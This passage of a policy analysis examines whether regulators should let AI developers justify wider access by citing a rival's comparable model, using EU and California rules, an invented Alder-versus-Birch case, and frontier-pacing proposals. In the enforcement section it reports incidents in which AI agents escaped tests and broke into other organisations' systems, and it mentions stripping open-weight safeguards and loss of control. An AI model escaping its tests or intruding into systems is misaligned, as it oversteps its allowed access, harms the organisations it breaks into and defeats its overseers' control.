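| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" route | A safe reference model | Rarely; the developer needs nearly complete information about the model | The developer, in its report to the AI Office | Whether a model that took this route can become a reference |
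| EU Code, acceptable risk and safety measures | The developer's own criteria | Not stated | The developer, in its framework and report | Whether "acceptable" means absolute or marginal risk |
| California SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | Public information from sources other than foundation models | No | The developer, with no required audit | Whether AI-written text on public websites counts |
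| California SB 53, decision to deploy | The developer's published framework | Not stated | The developer | Whether a rival's model can justify weaker safeguards |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The developer makes the first judgement in every row of the table, so it matters a great deal whether anyone checks it. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

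European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This threat matters more to a company that runs its model on its own servers than to a developer of open-weight models.

The first cases are unlikely to decide whether a developer can defend its conduct by pointing to a rival's model. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations concern incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has asked how many incidents there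 were, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and security afterwards. Showing that a competitor has an equally capable agent would not answer any of these questions.

Checking a parity claim would take more work than that, because officials would have to test at least two companies' models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

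More staff would not solve the whole problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that companies partly write, including what counts as safe and when testing can stop. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Any such taxonomy should include the choice of baseline. A company's report to the AI Office must compare its model's test scores with those of humans, where that applies, and across versions of the model. The Code's list of required results does not mention other developers' models, so a company that had relied on a comparison with one could leave it out of its results and mention it only in its reasons for going ahead.

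## What rules could a regulator apply when a developer claims parity?

Existing laws and codes do not settle whether parity justifies wider access, so a regulator asked to approve it on those grounds would have to choose a rule. An invented case shows that the choice of rule can reverse the outcome.

A company called Alder has opened its newest model to 200 vetted organisations. It now wants to sell the model to every customer with the same loose filters on cyber and biology questions. Alder justifies this by pointing to Birch, an open-weight model that a foreign company released last month. On the same tests, Birch scores 54% to 56% for Alder's model on building exploits, and 60% to 61% on practical virology. The regulator can approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions.

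### Ignoring Birch, or accepting the scores

A regulator could leave Birch out and compare Alder's model with a pre-AI baseline. It would order a trial in which some people have Alder's model and others have only the tools of 2023. If 45% of the people with the model completed a dangerous task, against 20% of the others, the regulator would approve general access only with filters strict enough to bring the model group's rate close to 20%.

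A fixed baseline without AI treats every applicant alike, whoever releases first, and the regulator needs to know nothing about Birch, the rival's model. But in three years anyone may be able to download a dozen models better than Birch, and the regulator would still require filters that hinder vaccine researchers and stop few attackers. Trials would also get harder to run, because people in the no-AI group would already have learned from years of using chatbots. The regulator could update the baseline every few years, but each update would include some rivals' models and gradually loosen the standard.

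At the other extreme, the regulator could treat parity as sufficient and approve access after checking the scores. The review could be done within days, which is an advantage when open-weight models trail the leading models by only about half a year.

But a two-point gap is less informative than it looks. If the exploit test has 500 independent tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the two models, at 95% confidence, is

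1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 500 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 500) = about 6 points

Alder's model could therefore be anywhere from 4 points worse than Birch's to 8 points better. If the measured gap stayed at two points, Alder would need a test of about 2,100 tasks to show that the true gap was under five points. The UK AI Security Institute's set of short cyber tasks has 70.

Even perfect scores would not show who can run Birch, which requests Alder's filters block, or what people could do with both models. The approach is also easy to exploit. Once Alder is approved, the next company can cite it in its own parity claim. A developer could also publish a small open-weight model trained to do well on the regulator's tests, then cite that model.

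### Asking for proof about attackers, or about Birch

A stricter regulator would require Alder to show, for each type of harm, that the people who would cause it already use Birch and would gain nothing from having both models. The findings in the table are invented, and the percentage increases follow from the earlier substitution formula.

| Harm | Evidence the regulator would want | Finding | Decision |
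|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by skilled hackers | Incident reports, records from companies that host Birch | 95% already use Birch, so harm would rise by about 5% | Loose cyber filters, if a 5% rise is tolerable |
| Novices seeking biological weapons | A trial of whether novices can get Birch running and use it | 40% already use Birch, so harm would rise by 150% | Strict biology filters |
| Accidents among ordinary users | Customer surveys, incident rates of both products | Most new customers would leave a less careful product | General access |
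| Loss of control | Tests of Alder's model | Birch makes little difference | Judge Alder's model by itself |

The figure for novices could change quickly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's own. Ordinary users do not need to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. The regulator should therefore look for stripped copies of Birch and for companies that host them, since hosting also spares users the need for expensive hardware. If the share of novices using Birch rose from 40% to 80% in six months, the effect of Alder's expansion would fall from a 150% rise to a 25% rise, so Alder would have a much better case if it waited.

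Hardly any evidence about attackers exists a month after a release, so the 95% in the table would probably be an estimate from experts Alder had hired. The burden of proof would therefore decide the case. If doubt counted against Alder, the result would be close to ignoring Birch, and if the regulator accepted the experts' guesses, it would be close to accepting the scores. Still, a regulator who requires this proof at least examines whether Alder's restraint protects anybody, while the parity argument assumes that it doesn't.

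The regulator could instead accept comparisons only with models that have been assessed and have reached the market lawfully. The EU code's lighter route and European railway rules contain versions of this rule. Birch would not qualify because its developer never submitted it for assessment in the regulator's jurisdiction, so Alder would have to argue from the risks of its own model. Since anyone can download Birch, the regulator could also assess it directly and let Alder cite it only if it proved safe enough to approve. Companies would then gain nothing by citing a careless developer's dangerous model.

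Alder can fairly reply that attackers can use Birch whether or not anyone approved it, so refusing makes nobody safer this year. The regulator's best answer is that if unassessed models counted, every careless release abroad would loosen the rules at home in later years, and companies would have less reason to submit their own models. Preventing that may justify some caution now, but the regulator should admit that the caution might not make anyone safer this year.

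### Limiting the total, or the time

Under any of these tests, many small increases in risk can add up unless the regulator keeps the pre-AI baseline fixed and counts every model's contribution together. A ceiling on total risk would limit the sum directly. Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 12 serious attacks a year from all models and estimates the current total, with Birch available, at 10. Alder's expansion would add 3 attacks a year with loose filters and 0.5 with strict ones. The regulator would refuse the loose version and approve the strict one, leaving an allowance of 1.5 attacks a year for other developers.

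The arithmetic is easy only because the numbers are invented. If the true total could be anywhere from 3 to 30, the regulator could not tell whether it exceeded a limit of 12. The regulator would also have to divide the allowance among developers. First come, first served would favour the fastest developers, while giving priority to the most useful models would require forecasts of their benefits. Birch also counts towards the total, although nobody can withdraw it. If Birch had raised the total to 13, the regulator would have to refuse even Alder's strict version or make other domestic developers tighten their safeguards, and Birch's developer would bear none of the burden.

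Since Alder's model is closed, the regulator could also approve the expansion for a limited time. It might allow general access for 90 days with strict filters, identity checks and monitoring, and specify in advance what would end that access, such as a universal jailbreak that Alder cannot fix within two days. Alder would then collect evidence that nobody has beforehand about how often customers attempt misuse, what gets past the filters and how quickly its staff notice. The permission should lapse unless Alder applies again, so that delay ends general access instead of extending it.

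A quiet trial period says little about rare disasters. If serious attacks happen at an average rate of λ a year, then

chance of none in 90 days = e^(−λ × 90/365)

The probability of seeing no attacks in 90 days falls to 5% only when λ, the expected number of attacks a year, is about 12. Ninety days without an attack is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with 12 attacks a year, the regulator's entire ceiling. Some attacks also take longer than 90 days to prepare. Closing access does not undo everything, because a competitor may by then have trained a model on the model's answers. Customers who have built products on Alder's model will also press for renewal, whatever the evidence.

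### If Alder asked to publish its weights

Alder could have made a bolder request and used Birch to justify publishing its model's weights. The table compares the two decisions.

| Rule | General access to the closed model | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI baseline | Yes, with strict filters | No, because users could remove the filters |
| Parity is sufficient | Yes, on Alder's terms | Yes |
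| Proof of substitution | Yes, with strict biology filters | No, because the biology filters would not last |
| Assessed reference model | Not on the strength of Birch | Not on the strength of Birch |
| Ceiling on total risk | Yes, with strict filters | No, because the total would pass 12 |
| Temporary expansion | Yes, for 90 days with strict filters | Impossible, because nobody can recall the weights |

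Only a rule based solely on scores would give Alder what it asked for. Four of the other rules would lead to general access with some strict filters, which is roughly how Anthropic released Fable 5. A regulator could also combine rules by using the pre-AI baseline to decide which skills are dangerous, allowing evidence about Birch only for harms where Alder can prove substitution, and making any approval temporary.

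### Scrutiny that depends on distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues use parity to decide how closely to examine a release. Their framework, published in November 2026, is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It covers open-weight models and sets three levels of scrutiny:

- A release that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
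- A release at parity needs standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- A release well below the frontier needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

In the hypothetical, Birch is two points below a leading closed model, so the framework would put it in the middle level. Birch might therefore not have had an outside audit. If the regulator accepted parity as sufficient, Alder could cite a lightly examined model to justify wider access to its own.

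Using a comparison with competitors to decide how thoroughly to test a model is safer than using it to grant approval, because a mistake about parity weakens the test instead of leading directly to a release. But the level of testing still depends on the frontier, so a model that could help with an attack today would be tested less in two years if the leading closed models had pulled far ahead, even though it would be no less dangerous. Z.ai's models have usually trailed the leading closed models, so the company benefits from a scheme that requires the least testing for trailing models.

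Other parts of the framework limit this effect. Tse and colleagues would suspend any release that crosses a red line, however common the capability. They would set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can strip an open-weight model's safeguards. They advise developers to review whether the cumulative trend in capability calls for a new threshold, and to retest when the "release mode" changes. A regulator could also require retesting when access to a closed model widens from 200 organisations to all customers, which is a similar change. California's law does not seem to require a new report in that case.

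The framework excludes loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. That is reasonable for a document about openness, but Birch's developer would need another standard for loss of control.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged access. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and then a wider group got access. These stages give a developer time to find problems, but Z.ai still published the weights at the end.

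### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that any company claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight versions of its models regularly, once they pass independent risk evaluations. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers build on Chinese models largely because they are cheap and because American open releases are occasional and unpredictable.

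The scheme would replace unassessed models like Birch with some that had passed an assessment in their home country, and these could serve as lawful reference models. Antitrust protection might also make it easier for companies to exchange unfiltered versions of their models, which a careful parity test requires.

The scheme's effect then depends on what counts as passing. If evaluators compare a scheduled release with the Chinese models already available, American companies can publish anything no more dangerous than the most dangerous of those. If evaluators use an absolute standard, some releases will fail and the schedule will become unpredictable, which is the problem the scheme is meant to solve. The absolute standard is still better, because a company cannot undo a release that it could have postponed.

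### Limits that remove the comparison

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would set limits for all leading developers, so that none could justify its conduct by citing a competitor's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents them from doing so. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

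In the November sequel, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation. One is that the government should be able to use a defined administrative process to block both the commercial release and internal use of models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also argued for a power to block dangerous deployments. Such a law would let a regulator refuse Alder, but "unacceptable" raises the same question as the EU code's "acceptable", and Alder could argue that Birch has already made the risk unavoidable. To rule out that argument, legislators would have to specify the baseline in the law.

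Lifland (2026) supports the blocking power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that arrangement, approval of Alder's expansion would not protect the company from a victim's lawsuit.

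Amodei's other main idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland's modelling suggests that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

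*People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, sets out OpenAI's own proposal. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair criticism of its enforcement but too harsh on the principle.

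OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or piece of a word as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. In the version Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November, each company would promise not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a milestone.

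In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in response, but listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity is measured after a model's first stage of training, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. This matters for parity because GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model, and so have the same perplexity at that stage, yet only GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding software flaws.

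These limits govern how fast companies build models. If Alder's model were under the limit, the regulator would still have to decide who may use it, and Alder could still cite Birch to justify wider access. Under common limits, companies couldn't use competition as an excuse for building faster, but they could still use it as an excuse for expanding access unless the limits also set minimum safeguards for access.

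Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes amending Amodei's waiting period so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for 90 days. Otherwise, Patel expects leading companies to stop releasing their best models, because preparing a public release takes effort that they could spend on research. Patel also argues that a company that does not trust its monitors to oversee public use has even less reason to trust them to oversee AI that designs the next AI.

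Under the amendment, Alder could not use the model for research on a successor while only 200 organisations have it, so a refusal would hold back the company's research as well as its sales. That would give Alder a new reason to claim parity and put more pressure on the regulator to accept. It would also give Alder a stronger reason to build good safeguards, provided the regulator did not let it win wider access by pointing to Birch instead. Patel accepts that companies should build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks before release.

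Patel's claim that internal research is the greater danger is plausible for misaligned models, but it does not hold for every danger. A model that answers questions about viruses too freely may be a serious risk when 100 million strangers can use it, but a small one when its only users are employees who never ask about viruses. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) is largely persuaded by Patel's essay but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research.

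### What to do about Birch itself

Refusing wider access to Alder does not remove Birch, and other models like Birch will follow. A regulator can act on the source of the spread, strengthen society's defences or relax the standard for domestic developers.

Acting at the source makes most sense while few developers can build such a model, because preventing one release also prevents every copy of it. Within its jurisdiction, a regulator could require an assessment before anyone publishes weights, and require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But an attacker can still supply the missing material through documents or a search tool. Making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge is less reliable, because researchers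 have undone the best such methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

Birch's developer is abroad, so the regulator must find something within its reach. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For Birch, the most promising chokepoints are probably the companies that host it. For Birch's successor, they are the chips and the stronger American models that its developer would want to learn from.

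The United States has so far chosen measures short of a ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can help them extract a model's reasoning. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) co-wrote a report that found much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The report recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction, building an American alternative and working with allies. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models.

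Disclosure would show which businesses depend on models like Birch, much of which the committee found hard to track. It would not affect attackers, because they would not report themselves. Measures against distillation bear more directly on parity because they could lengthen the lag, though how much depends on how heavily rivals rely on American models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they draw on would be less capable.

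Agreement with China would go further. Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, and the think tank IFP recommends that they write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead would allow. He would therefore pause AI research first and negotiate an international deal. The disagreement matters less for a decision about Birch, since a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, whatever governments agree.

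Stronger defences would work against Birch, Alder's model and later models. In the invented figures, refusing Alder's expansion, even with strict filters, would keep the total at 10 serious attacks a year instead of 10.5. Allowing the expansion but adding a defence that stopped 30% of all attacks would bring the total to about 7.4. Tse and colleagues suggest mandatory checks on DNA orders, better cybersecurity and public education about manipulation. They add that open models can help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own systems. But defences take time to install, and hospitals, laboratories and software owners bear most of the cost. A regulator could make developers help to pay, and it has good reason to ask this of a developer that cites a dangerous model to justify wider access.

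The argument for a lower standard is that strict rules at home may send customers abroad. The House committee's report found that price, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving Americans to Chinese models, and the Manhattan Institute cites tests in which such models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. If Alder's customers would otherwise use Birch, keeping them out of Alder's better-protected product could make things worse. But this supports widening access only if Alder keeps its filters and monitoring, because they are what make its product the better choice.

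Lowering the bar makes sense only when a skill is freely available, nearly every attacker who wants it has it, and defenders have had time to respond. A filter on that skill then mostly hinders honest users. A temporary override, like the president's in the old export procedure, would allow the regulator to lower the bar without letting every foreign release change the rules immediately. For Alder, the regulator could keep both filters for six months while it worked on hosting companies and while software owners repaired the flaws that the two models can find. It could then relax the cyber filter if the evidence showed that attackers had long since moved to Birch. The biology filter would stay until laboratories that sell DNA checked their orders, even if Birch scored higher than Alder's model by then.
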